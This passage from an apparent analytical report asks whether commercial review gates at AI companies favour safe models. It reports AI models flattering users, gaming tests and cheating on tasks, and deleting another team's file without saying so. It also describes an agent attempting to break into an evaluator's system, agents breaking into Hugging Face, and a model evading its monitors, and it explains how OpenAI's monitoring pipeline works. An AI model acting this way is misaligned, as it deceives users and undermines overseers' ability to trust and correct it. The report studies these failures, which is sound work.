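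| Rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
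| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People liked the flattering adviser moderately more and trusted it more, and it changed their view of the dispute considerably. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

Participants also called the flattering model "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one, so a customer survey about bias might well reveal nothing wrong. A warm, human tone did not significantly change how strongly participants believed they were in the right. OpenAI's testers and the angry users of April 2025 both reacted to gushing language, so they might not have noticed a model that endorsed bad decisions in a dry, professional voice.

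These experiments probably exaggerate the trade-off that companies face. They compared a flattering model with a critical one and included no neutral model, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. A model that disagreed tactfully might lose much less popularity than one told to find the user's behavior unacceptable. The experiments also relied on participants saying they would come back. OpenAI's A/B test partly fills that gap because it recorded what people did, but the company never published the size of the effect.

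*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or a popular model in its default state. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and wanted to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one, which suggests that flattery is already standard. The results also suggest that some users can tell which chatbot taught them something, even though they prefer the other.

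Reducing flattery need not take much work. Lee also mentions a Georgia Tech simulation where a single instruction to do more than agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. If that holds up with real users, the main obstacle is what companies expect customers to want.

### Training models to win customers

A company can use customers' choices to train a model as well as to select one. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how this affects honesty. They had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or story, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, played by another model, GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained each model on its winning messages and, in one version,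 also on the audience's reasons.

After training, they tested each model head-to-head against its original version on new material, and used a third model to check for false product claims, disinformation and other harms. The table shows the results for the training method that included the audience's reasons. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50% of the contests.

| Job and model | Contests won after training | Harm measured | Before | After |
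|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The paper's summary reports these changes as relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation for Qwen on social media. For sales and elections, it also pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another. The absolute rates are a better guide. Even after training, at least 92% of messages in every row were free of the harm being measured.

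Qwen's rise on social media is large and was stable when El and Zou repeated the check. Llama's rise in false product claims is barely distinguishable from noise, because repeated checks of the untrained model gave figures between 1.8% and 2.5%. Qwen made more false product claims but sold hardly anything extra, so it is doubtful that the audience was rewarding the falsehoods. Training a model on its own writing might cause some drift by itself. An experiment that trained models on randomly chosen messages would help to separate this effect from the audience's influence.

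The main reason for caution is that the simulated audience can't look up a claim, return a disappointing product or warn friends. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications. They also asked people to compare sales pitches, and the trained Llama's pitch won in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This confirms that the training made pitches more persuasive, but the comparison didn't test whether buyers would have stayed persuaded once the product arrived.

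The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the characters by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies, the models gained at least as much popularity. On average, false product claims still rose, by 18%, and so did populist rhetoric, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behavior on social media fell slightly. Training for popularity seems to make some kinds of dishonesty more common under some conditions, but these results don't show that markets corrupt models in general.

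### When users object

GPT-4o is also the best example of customers rejecting a dangerous product. People who had not been part of the trial complained at once. Fortune reported that users found the new model ridiculous and unhelpful, the opposite of what a company hoping for more engagement would want. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and got a reply that the idea had potential. Within three days of the full release, OpenAI decided to withdraw the update, with no regulator or court involved.

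An A/B test adds up many small reactions, which is probably why the trial users liked what the public disliked. Compliments are pleasant at first but become tiresome with repetition, and a screenshot of a chatbot praising a terrible idea embarrasses the company in front of people who never saw the original conversation. OpenAI similarly said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. If users tire of flattery, a longer trial would align marketability more closely with safety.

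The return of GPT-4o in August counts against the idea that users come to prefer the safer system over time. Many of the people who demanded it back had used it for months, and one told Altman that the replacement had killed off a friend. These users had grown more attached with time, so a longer trial would have recorded them as loyal customers.

The public reaction in April also led to only a partial fix. OpenAI restored a version from March, which Altman had counted among the updates that were too sycophantic. The company kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. Hundreds of millions of people went back to a model that was still sycophantic, and the complaints died down. Fortune (2025) quoted experts who saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem and thought that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies train their models.

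Other commercial pressures took longer to build. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI and some others say it remains unclear how far chatbots cause such crises. But OpenAI responded by consulting mental health experts, and Stanford psychiatrists who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o found the new model better at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI also said that changes in October reduced replies that broke its mental health guidelines by 65%. So managers did come to consider harm to users, but months after the launch review that might have prevented some of it.

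### What business customers want

A company that uses AI to keep its accounts pays the tax penalty if the system agrees with a wrong figure, so it has little reason to want a system that flatters it. In Tsoy's model of firms that buy AI from a common supplier, the buyers' losses from such errors drive investment in safety. These losses are the strongest reason to expect marketability to favor the safer system.

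It seems plausible that businesses pay extra for safety, but the belief rests mainly on their incentives, with less direct evidence. According to the Journal article that Low reposted, Anthropic had edged ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients by December 2025. That fits Fortune's view of Anthropic's appeal to big businesses, but price or skill at programming could also explain the lead. To settle the question, we would need to see which model businesses choose when two are equally capable and similarly priced, but one makes fewer serious mistakes.

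OpenAI's behavior under pressure is mixed evidence on whether users prefer the safer system. Altman's December memo called for better speed and reliability as well as more personalization, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, so he evidently thought customers cared about more than charm. But the company was also about to release a model that executives hoped would appeal to programmers and businesses, and according to the Journal, they overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it.

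Business buyers, like companies that rely on A/B tests, can mistake users' approval for accuracy. For example, an insurer might buy an assistant for its claims handlers. The handlers like an assistant that confirms their estimates, but the insurer pays for every wrong estimate. Managers will probably choose the flattering assistant if they survey the handlers, but probably not if they audit a sample of claims. The buyer's interest in accuracy protects it only when the person choosing the system sees the errors.

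Other businesses use AI to influence people outside the company, and its mistakes can be profitable for them. In one of El and Zou's examples, a seller wants a pitch for a watch case. Before training, the model doesn't mention the material. After training on the audience's choices and reasons, it describes soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentions. US consumer law prohibits deceptive claims of this kind, so the seller could eventually be held liable. Until then, the seller has a more persuasive pitch and good reason to renew the contract, while the buyer bears the loss.

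## Do predictability and low cost make a system safer?

Managers at a review gate also prefer projects that are predictable and cheap. Whether these preferences make a system safer depends on what the managers are predicting and what they are saving money on. Preferring predictability could keep out erratic agents, and preferring low cost could lead to more testing, since a company can run a cheap test more often than an expensive one.

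### Three meanings of predictability

A manager who calls a project predictable may mean that it will finish on time and earn roughly the amount forecast in the business case. An engineer may mean that the system is reliable in everyday use, for example that a coding agent fixes nine out of ten ordinary bugs, week after week. Someone worried about safety wants to know what the agent will do in a rare or high-stakes situation, such as when it cannot fix the bug and has found the password to the live database.

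Gates measure the schedule, the likely return and everyday reliability because a team can report these by the day of the meeting. But everyday reliability seems to be a poor predictor of how an agent behaves under strain, which limits its value as evidence of safety. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on puzzle games with planted ways to cheat. Most of the models cheated more as the researchers made the games harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models on twenty programming tasks, more of the models tended to cheat on harder tasks. An agent may therefore look more honest when tested on customers' everyday work than it would on a task near the limit of its ability.

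*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested an extreme case by giving five models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 attempts, although it had never endorsed a shortcut in its answers to 200 dilemmas. Across the five models, answers about shortcuts did not predict behavior, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, once misconfigured a hacking exercise and made it impossible to complete. According to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but the attempt could have succeeded if that system had been less secure.

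### Does safety improve with capability?

Developers make a model more reliable largely by making it more capable. If more capable models were also safer, a review process that rewarded capability would reward safety too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether they are safer on 26 chat models that are now long out of date, but their method is still useful.

They first collected each model's results on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that the average model scored 0 and the spread was the same for all of them. They then calculated

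capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. A standard technique, principal component analysis, sets the weights so that this one number captures as much as possible of the variation between models. It captured 70.8%.

Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

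1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, or 100%, and exactly reversed rankings give −100%. Suppose there are five models, and the safety ranking swaps the top two and also the bottom two. Four models have moved by one place, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

The table shows some of the results. Ren and colleagues arranged every score so that higher meant safer.

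| Benchmark | What a model needs to do well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognize everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |

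The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the top three rows seem to measure much the same thing as the capability benchmarks. A company could train a bigger model and present its higher scores on these rows as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The more capable models also flattered users more. Scores rose with capability on benchmarks of moral knowledge but not on benchmarks of conduct, though Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each case.

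Later work on honesty is mostly consistent with this. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether a model knows the truth separately from whether it tells the truth under pressure. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between models' safety and their ratings on LM Arena, which record what users prefer and so roughly measure marketability.

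The evidence on reward hacking is more encouraging. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that models that solved more programming problems generally cheated less, although o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more than this trend would suggest on ambiguous problems. It could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents long programming projects with some tests they could see and others they could not. Strong and weak models both did nearly perfectly on the visible tests. The hidden tests showed that weaker models had often written code to fit the visible ones, and even the strongest had done so to some extent. A manager who saw only the results of the visible tests would have rated all these agents about equally.

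*LPS-Bench* (2026) also supports the optimists' view. It found that more capable models, especially those with private weights, acted more safely during long computer tasks. The benchmark excluded runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so its results don't cover what agents do when things go badly wrong.

These relationships tend to weaken as researchers add models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) at first found a moderate correlation of 0.45 between capability and misalignment (the tendency to act against what people intended) among 21 models, but the correlation fell to 0.16 with 40 models. Within individual companies, correlations between capability and safety were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged near zero. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6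 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

What a company trains its model to do probably matters more than how capable the model is. AISI concluded this about cheating after running hacking exercises in which every model sometimes cheated, with no clear trend by capability. *Coding or Cheating?* reports that recent Claude models no longer have the reward hacking problems users described in earlier ones. With three runs per task, it could easily have missed rarer cases, but it suggests that a developer can reduce reward hacking by working on it. A gate that rewards capability would therefore have a relative pass rate somewhat below 1 for crude cheating. For dishonesty, the rate would be around 1 or perhaps higher.

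### Cheating by models already on sale

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes a reward hacking test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that testers run each variant five times. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

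| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Every model in the table had passed its developer's commercial review, which shows that such a review can approve an agent that cheats in most of these runs. Google approved both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it evidently either had no fixed limit on cheating between the two models' rates or did not measure cheating this way.

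The figures do not give a relative pass rate, which would require running the same test on the candidates that companies rejected. Those candidates may have been even worse. The difference between OpenAI and Google may also come from OpenAI training its model better before the review, rather than from the review itself. The order near the top is uncertain too, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

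A good score on cheating does not mean a model is safe in other ways. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Low rates of cheating also might not last when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

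Gray Swan has ties to the companies it ranks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also leads the safety committee of OpenAI's board, as Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) notes. OpenAI's model ranked first. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Anyone can download the results, but they would be more convincing if a laboratory with no such ties repeated the tests. Still, public scores let business customers compare how often agents cheat before choosing one, which they have mostly been unable to do.

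### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors models during training and testing, and gives a figure for the cost of this safeguard. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

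OpenAI estimates that all this uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the cost as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high. If monitored inference is a fraction m of a company's original computing, monitoring takes up

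0.2m / (1 + 0.2m)

of the new total. That is about 9% if half of the computing is monitored inference and about 17% if all of it is.

The August estimate covered internal research, and a spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers. In September, the company released GPT-6 Astra, a model skilled enough at hacking that OpenAI had slowed its development. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now also monitors all the work Astra does with tools for customers, at "significant compute cost", but gives no percentage.

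Monitoring that adds 20% to inference costs can look very expensive in a commercial review. Suppose a product brings in $100 million a year, inference costs $40 million and everything else costs $45 million, leaving a profit of $15 million. Monitoring all the inference would cost another $8 million and cut the profit to $7 million. The benefit is fewer incidents, which appears in the business case only if someone estimates it. If a serious incident would cost the company $400 million, monitoring pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of one by at least two percentage points, but few managers could say with confidence whether it does.

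Monitoring also interrupts customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to hacking. In ChatGPT and in OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, the system may ask the user to review an action before it continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wants.

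Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million tasks involve unauthorized action. A monitor that catches 99% of these and wrongly stops 0.5% of the others halts 99 dangerous tasks and about 5,000 legitimate ones. Managers who study customer satisfaction would see the 5,000 annoyed users but not the 99 accidents avoided. They might reasonably conclude that the monitor had made the product less predictable, and in the everyday sense they would be right, even though it had made the agent's worst conduct less likely to do damage.

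Simple monitoring seems to work on the misbehavior seen so far, which is the strongest reason to pay for it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, includes no case in which an agent had effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. Companies do not always use it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards it was already using for customers would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had concentrated its internal monitoring on the work it thought riskiest. The company does not attribute this choice to cost, but one would expect selective monitoring when monitoring is expensive.

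A model can become safer without becoming less convenient to use. OpenAI built a test in which agents could attack the surrounding security system instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI reports that Astra also responded more safely to harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones. Training that produces these results satisfies customers and could reduce how often the monitor needs to step in. But OpenAI also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and can sometimes evade the monitors when researchers tell it to. As models improve, companies may get less protection from monitoring for the same money.

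### Shorter and more automated reviews

Managers can also save money and time on the review itself. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had been given six months with GPT-4, and one said they found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with a new model, o3. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. Testers also worked on earlier versions of a model instead of the one the company released. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that the earlier versions were basically identical to the released ones.

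Companies seem to have responded to the complaint about which versions get tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside testers of GPT-5 received the final launch candidates as well as early versions. The institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran its last safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

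Reviewers still have limited time. AISI reads transcripts by hand to check whether cheating has inflated a model's results, because models do not reliably admit to cheating when asked. It warns that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time for this, and notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models can therefore require longer reviews while competition pushes companies to shorten them.

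The American public radio network NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of new features. Human reviewers had made most of these decisions until then. Under the plan, product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, along with any requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated questions. Internal documents seen by NPR suggested that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

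A good argument for cheap, standardized checks is that companies actually carry them out. Suppose a company makes 1,000 product changes a year and 50 of them have a serious fault. Its experts have time to examine 100 changes chosen at random and find 80% of the faults in those, so they catch about four. An automated check that finds only 30% of faults but covers every change catches 15. Its results also don't vary with deadline pressure, and a busy manager has less reason to skip it. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor on more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks, far more than OpenAI's staff could have read closely.

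But when the fault is new, a check written for known faults might catch none of the 50, while the experts would still catch a few. Cheap checks can also measure the wrong thing. Asking GPT-5.6 about 200 dilemmas costs less than watching it attempt impossible programming tasks, but a company that only asked would have concluded that the model never takes shortcuts. Standardized tests also become less informative if developers train models on the questions, so Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private.

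Automation is therefore a clear improvement where nobody was checking before, but it is riskier where it replaces human reviewers. Meta's defense depends on correctly identifying low-risk changes. If that relies on product teams' own answers, a team that has not recognized a danger will not report it. OpenAI expected the update that made GPT-4o more flattering to be a subtle change, so a questionnaire might well have classified it as low-risk.

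For Astra, OpenAI combined the two approaches. It automatically repeated the attacks that had broken earlier safeguards, and it had people and AI systems look for unrecorded attacks in new rounds of testing. The repeated attacks are cheap enough to run before every update, but the search for new ones has no set end, so managers who want to save time will probably cut it first.

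## Do companies stop the projects their reviews tell them to stop?

Testing an AI model before release helps only if managers act on the results. Research on ordinary products suggests that managers often don't. In experiments where a project was missing its targets, between 30% and 100% of participants kept it going, depending on the circumstances. Researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing to fund a project despite evidence that it should be stopped.

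The research covers products that are likely to lose money, so it shows how firmly managers apply criteria they already use, but not how they would respond to danger.

### Keeping a failed product on the market

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) describes experiments in which senior executives decided what to do about a new product that was failing after launch. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) gives the numbers. When 20 academic experts saw the financial figures, all 20 chose to drop the product. Among the executives, between 45% and 100% kept it, depending on the version of the experiment. Even in the control group, 14 of 41 kept it.

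Schmidt describes an early draft of the 1997 paper in which all 15 executives in the baseline group kept the product. Executives who stayed committed to it interpreted negative information as positive in 133 of 136 cases.

That could mean they were protecting their reputations, or that they sincerely believed the product would recover. Biyalogorsky and colleagues designed a new experiment to separate these explanations. About two-thirds of the 142 participants were MBA students, and the rest were middle managers taking an executive MBA. They read about a company considering whether to spend $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved valve for large trucks.

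Some participants made the launch decision, learned that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and then took charge of the product. Others only gave their boss an anonymous opinion, spent the next two years on a different project, and came back to help decide whether to continue with the valve. By then, its market share was well below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could correct. The company could sell the equipment for a guaranteed sum, substantially more than it could expect to earn by continuing.

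The researchers excluded 12 people who had not wanted to launch the valve or probably would not have. Of the other 130 people, 68 (52%) kept it on the market.

To find out why, the researchers modeled how people revised their beliefs. For market share, the model was

new belief = a × new information + b × old belief about market share + c × old opinion of the whole project

Someone who weighs the evidence properly combines the new information with what they already believed about market share. Their general opinion of the project should have no further effect, so c should be zero. But c was positive for both market share and market growth. People who had liked the project at the start thought the same sales figures were less bad.

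They also tended to decide that a factor was less important when they thought it had turned out badly. Yet an analyst had reported that market share accounted for 70% of the valve's financial success, and nothing in the new information changed that.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that people continued mainly because they held on to their first impressions, rather than because they were responsible for the launch. Their figures are less decisive. Being responsible multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3 in a simple comparison, and by about 2.2 once the researchers accounted for people's revised opinions of the project. The second estimate isn't statistically significant, mostly because it is less precise, so responsibility may well matter too. The more useful result is that people with no stake in the launch also continued if they had thought well of the project beforehand.

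Boulding and colleagues tried five ways of making executives more willing to stop a project. Giving them better information did little. Having them set their own stopping rule at launch also did little, and some ignored their rule. Committing them in advance to a rule someone else had chosen helped more, as did bringing in a new person to make the final decision. Bringing in a new person worked slightly better, but neither method completely removed the bias toward continuing. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite research on commercial lending that similarly found that changing the decision maker reduced this tendency but did not end it.

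### Innovative products and line extensions

Managers seem to give exciting products more chances. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone (1998) asked managers to review a hypothetical project at successive gates. Some managers reviewed an innovative product, and others reviewed a slightly smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. Both groups saw the same forecasts, which got worse at each gate. Managers reviewing the innovative product were more optimistic, felt more committed and were more likely to continue.

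Schmidt's dissertation gives detailed figures for an experiment with the same design. The 285 participants came from executive MBA programs and had an average of seven years' work experience, but less than two in product development. They reviewed an electronic sensor for cars. The innovative version was either an airbag sensor that a new material would keep working for decades or a brake sensor that a new design would make far cheaper. Top management wanted a profit and a market share of at least 30%.

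| Gate | Market share | Yearly profit | Cost of the next step | Chose to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first market and technical study | 28% (forecast) | $2.2 million | $3.2 million | 82% innovative, 72% line extension |
| Before launch | 24% (forecast) | $0.7 million | $12 million | 43% innovative, 30% line extension |
| After launch | 19% (actual) | Loss of $1.5 million | $0.25 million | About 42% overall, no significant difference |

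The percentages in the first row don't prove that anyone made a mistake. The project had barely missed one target and still looked profitable, so a reasonable manager might have paid for the next stage. The difference between the two products is better evidence of bias because their forecasts were the same. The votes in the last row are harder to defend, since about two in five participants chose to keep a sensor that was losing money. Participants were slightly more willing to continue than they had been before launch, perhaps because the next step was cheap.

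At the first of these gates, people were more lenient if they had chosen the project themselves or if the product was innovative, but the two together made little further difference. Among people who had inherited a line extension from a predecessor, 60% continued the project, compared with 79% of those who had inherited an innovative product and about 84% of those who had chosen the project themselves, whether or not it was innovative.

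Schmidt also varied the source of the forecasts. Some participants read that the forecasts came from prestigious research firms with a record of accuracy, and others read that they came from sales staff with little training whose past forecasts had been unreliable. The source had no effect on the decisions. Boulding and colleagues also got poor results from improving the information. Together, these findings suggest that better evidence alone may not change many decisions.

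Enthusiasm for novelty can be reasonable outside the laboratory. Schmidt cites earlier work in which highly innovative products were about ten percent more likely to succeed than the least innovative ones. A few also become enormous successes, a possibility that a forecast may not capture. But the participants had no figures suggesting that the innovative sensor would earn more.

### Sponsors, sunk costs and moving thresholds

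Money already spent should not affect whether a company continues a project. Managers should compare what the project is likely to earn from now on with what it will cost to finish and what the company could get by stopping. But people find it hard to write off a large investment, and they like to finish what they have started. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite research on information technology projects in which the wish to finish best explained escalation, or continued investment in a failing project. Managers had replaced the goal of making money with the goal of completing the system.

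Klingebiel and Esser (2020) found something similar at a real company. *Stage-Gate Escalation* examines how Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker, funded projects through its gates. Early on, the market was so uncertain that business cases were hard to disprove. Later, better information became available, but teams were increasingly concerned with finishing and had less reason to update the case. When someone did lower a forecast, the company gave the project more attention, which appeared to make cancellation less likely. They found the same three patterns in data from a second company.

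Surprisingly, a worse forecast could protect a project, possibly because senior managers who hear that a project is struggling start looking for ways to rescue it. Whatever the reason, a gate that depends on people reporting bad news has a problem if nobody updates the figures and the bad news that is reported doesn't lead to a stop.

Projects also have sponsors who argue for them. In *Advocacy, Performance, and Threshold Influences on Decisions to Terminate New Product Development*, Green, Welsh and Dehler (2003) treated the decision to end a project as the outcome of such arguments. In their account, the decision depends on how well managers think the project is performing and on the lowest performance they will accept, which researchers can't observe directly. They also studied how a project's radicalness influences managers' judgments of it.

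They used survival analysis, a method that doctors use to study how long patients live. For projects, it estimates the chance of termination over time:

chance of termination in a period = projects ended during the period / projects still running when it began

If a company has 40 projects running in January and ends four of them by the end of March, the chance of a project being ended that quarter is 10%. The method can use data on projects still running when the study ends, which matters here because the projects nobody stops are of most interest.

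The hidden threshold helps explain how a sponsor can save a project without anyone openly ignoring the rules. Suppose gatekeepers normally require a score of 60 out of 100 and a project scores 50. Its sponsor can persuade them either that the true score is higher or that the project is strategically important and needs only 45. In the second case, the minutes will show that the project met its criteria. A high-ranking sponsor can probably persuade gatekeepers more easily, since they may depend on that person for budgets and promotions.

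Share prices provide some evidence that companies keep failing projects too long. Statman and Caldwell report in *Applying Behavioral Finance to Capital Budgeting* that share prices generally rose when companies ended losing projects. Lockheed's shares rose 18% after it stopped making its L-1011 airliner. The rise suggests that investors had expected Lockheed to keep losing money on the plane after it made financial sense to stop. However, a company may announce a cancellation along with other news, so share prices are only a rough guide to whether companies keep projects too long.

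### How one mistake affects the next decision

Managers also bring experience from earlier projects to gate reviews. In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) asked 126 innovation managers to decide whether to launch another hypothetical airbag sensor. The company had allocated €15.68 million to the project and would need to spend €3 million more. The sensor had missed every target, and its forecast profit was only €250,000 a year, so recovering the extra spending alone would take 12 years.

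Before deciding whether to fund an airbag sensor, each manager read about a mistake they had supposedly made with a brake sensor. Some read that they had supported a launch that failed, and others read that they had advised against a launch and then seen a competitor succeed with a similar product. The second group was more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by an average of 1.2 points on an 11-point scale.

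The effect is small to moderate, and the statistical model explained only about 5% of the variation between managers. The experiment also had no group without a past mistake, so it can't show whether missing out made managers bolder, a flop made them more cautious, or both.

In a second experiment, Nickel and colleagues studied the regret that 176 managers expected to feel. Managers who had wrongly dropped a project expected to regret dropping the next one, which increased escalation among those strongly motivated by gains. Managers who had wrongly continued a project expected to regret doing so again, which reduced escalation, but only among those less concerned with security and avoiding losses.

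The same mechanism could weaken reviews at AI companies without any change in the rules. If a company holds back a model and a rival then succeeds with a similar one, its managers may be more willing to approve the next doubtful model. A harmful release could make them less willing, as seems to have happened at OpenAI after it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

Other research on emotions and experience gives mixed results, as an overview of earlier studies by Nickel and colleagues shows:

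- In an experiment with 136 people, earlier success delayed the exit from a failing venture, especially when the feedback was ambiguous. Other work suggests that success makes managers feel secure enough to let a project go.
- Experiments with 462 people found that negative feelings reduced escalation only among those responsible for the original decision. Roeth and colleagues (2020), who tested 366 people, found that negative feelings increased escalation overall.
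- Careful analysis did not reliably help. In the experiment by Roeth and colleagues, a rational style of deciding increased escalation among people in a negative mood, while an intuitive style reduced it among people in a positive one.
- Experiments with 208 people found that escalation was highest for goals people had set themselves and lowest for goals they had inherited. Responsibility did not explain the difference, which is closer to the view of Biyalogorsky and colleagues than to Schmidt's.

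The studies use different tasks, and most rely on hypothetical projects, so some disagreement is expected. They agree more on whether people escalate than on why. The reasons matter for designing a review, because a new decision maker helps if people escalate out of a sense of responsibility for the project, but helps less if that person has read the same optimistic business case.

### Stopping good projects

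Reviews can also lead companies to drop promising projects. Nickel and colleagues note that these mistakes are hard to count, because a company may never discover one unless a competitor succeeds with something similar. For projects that companies did pursue, they report that 40% to over 80% fell short in some industries. Those figures overstate the rate of bad decisions, since some of the projects were reasonable to pursue but turned out badly.

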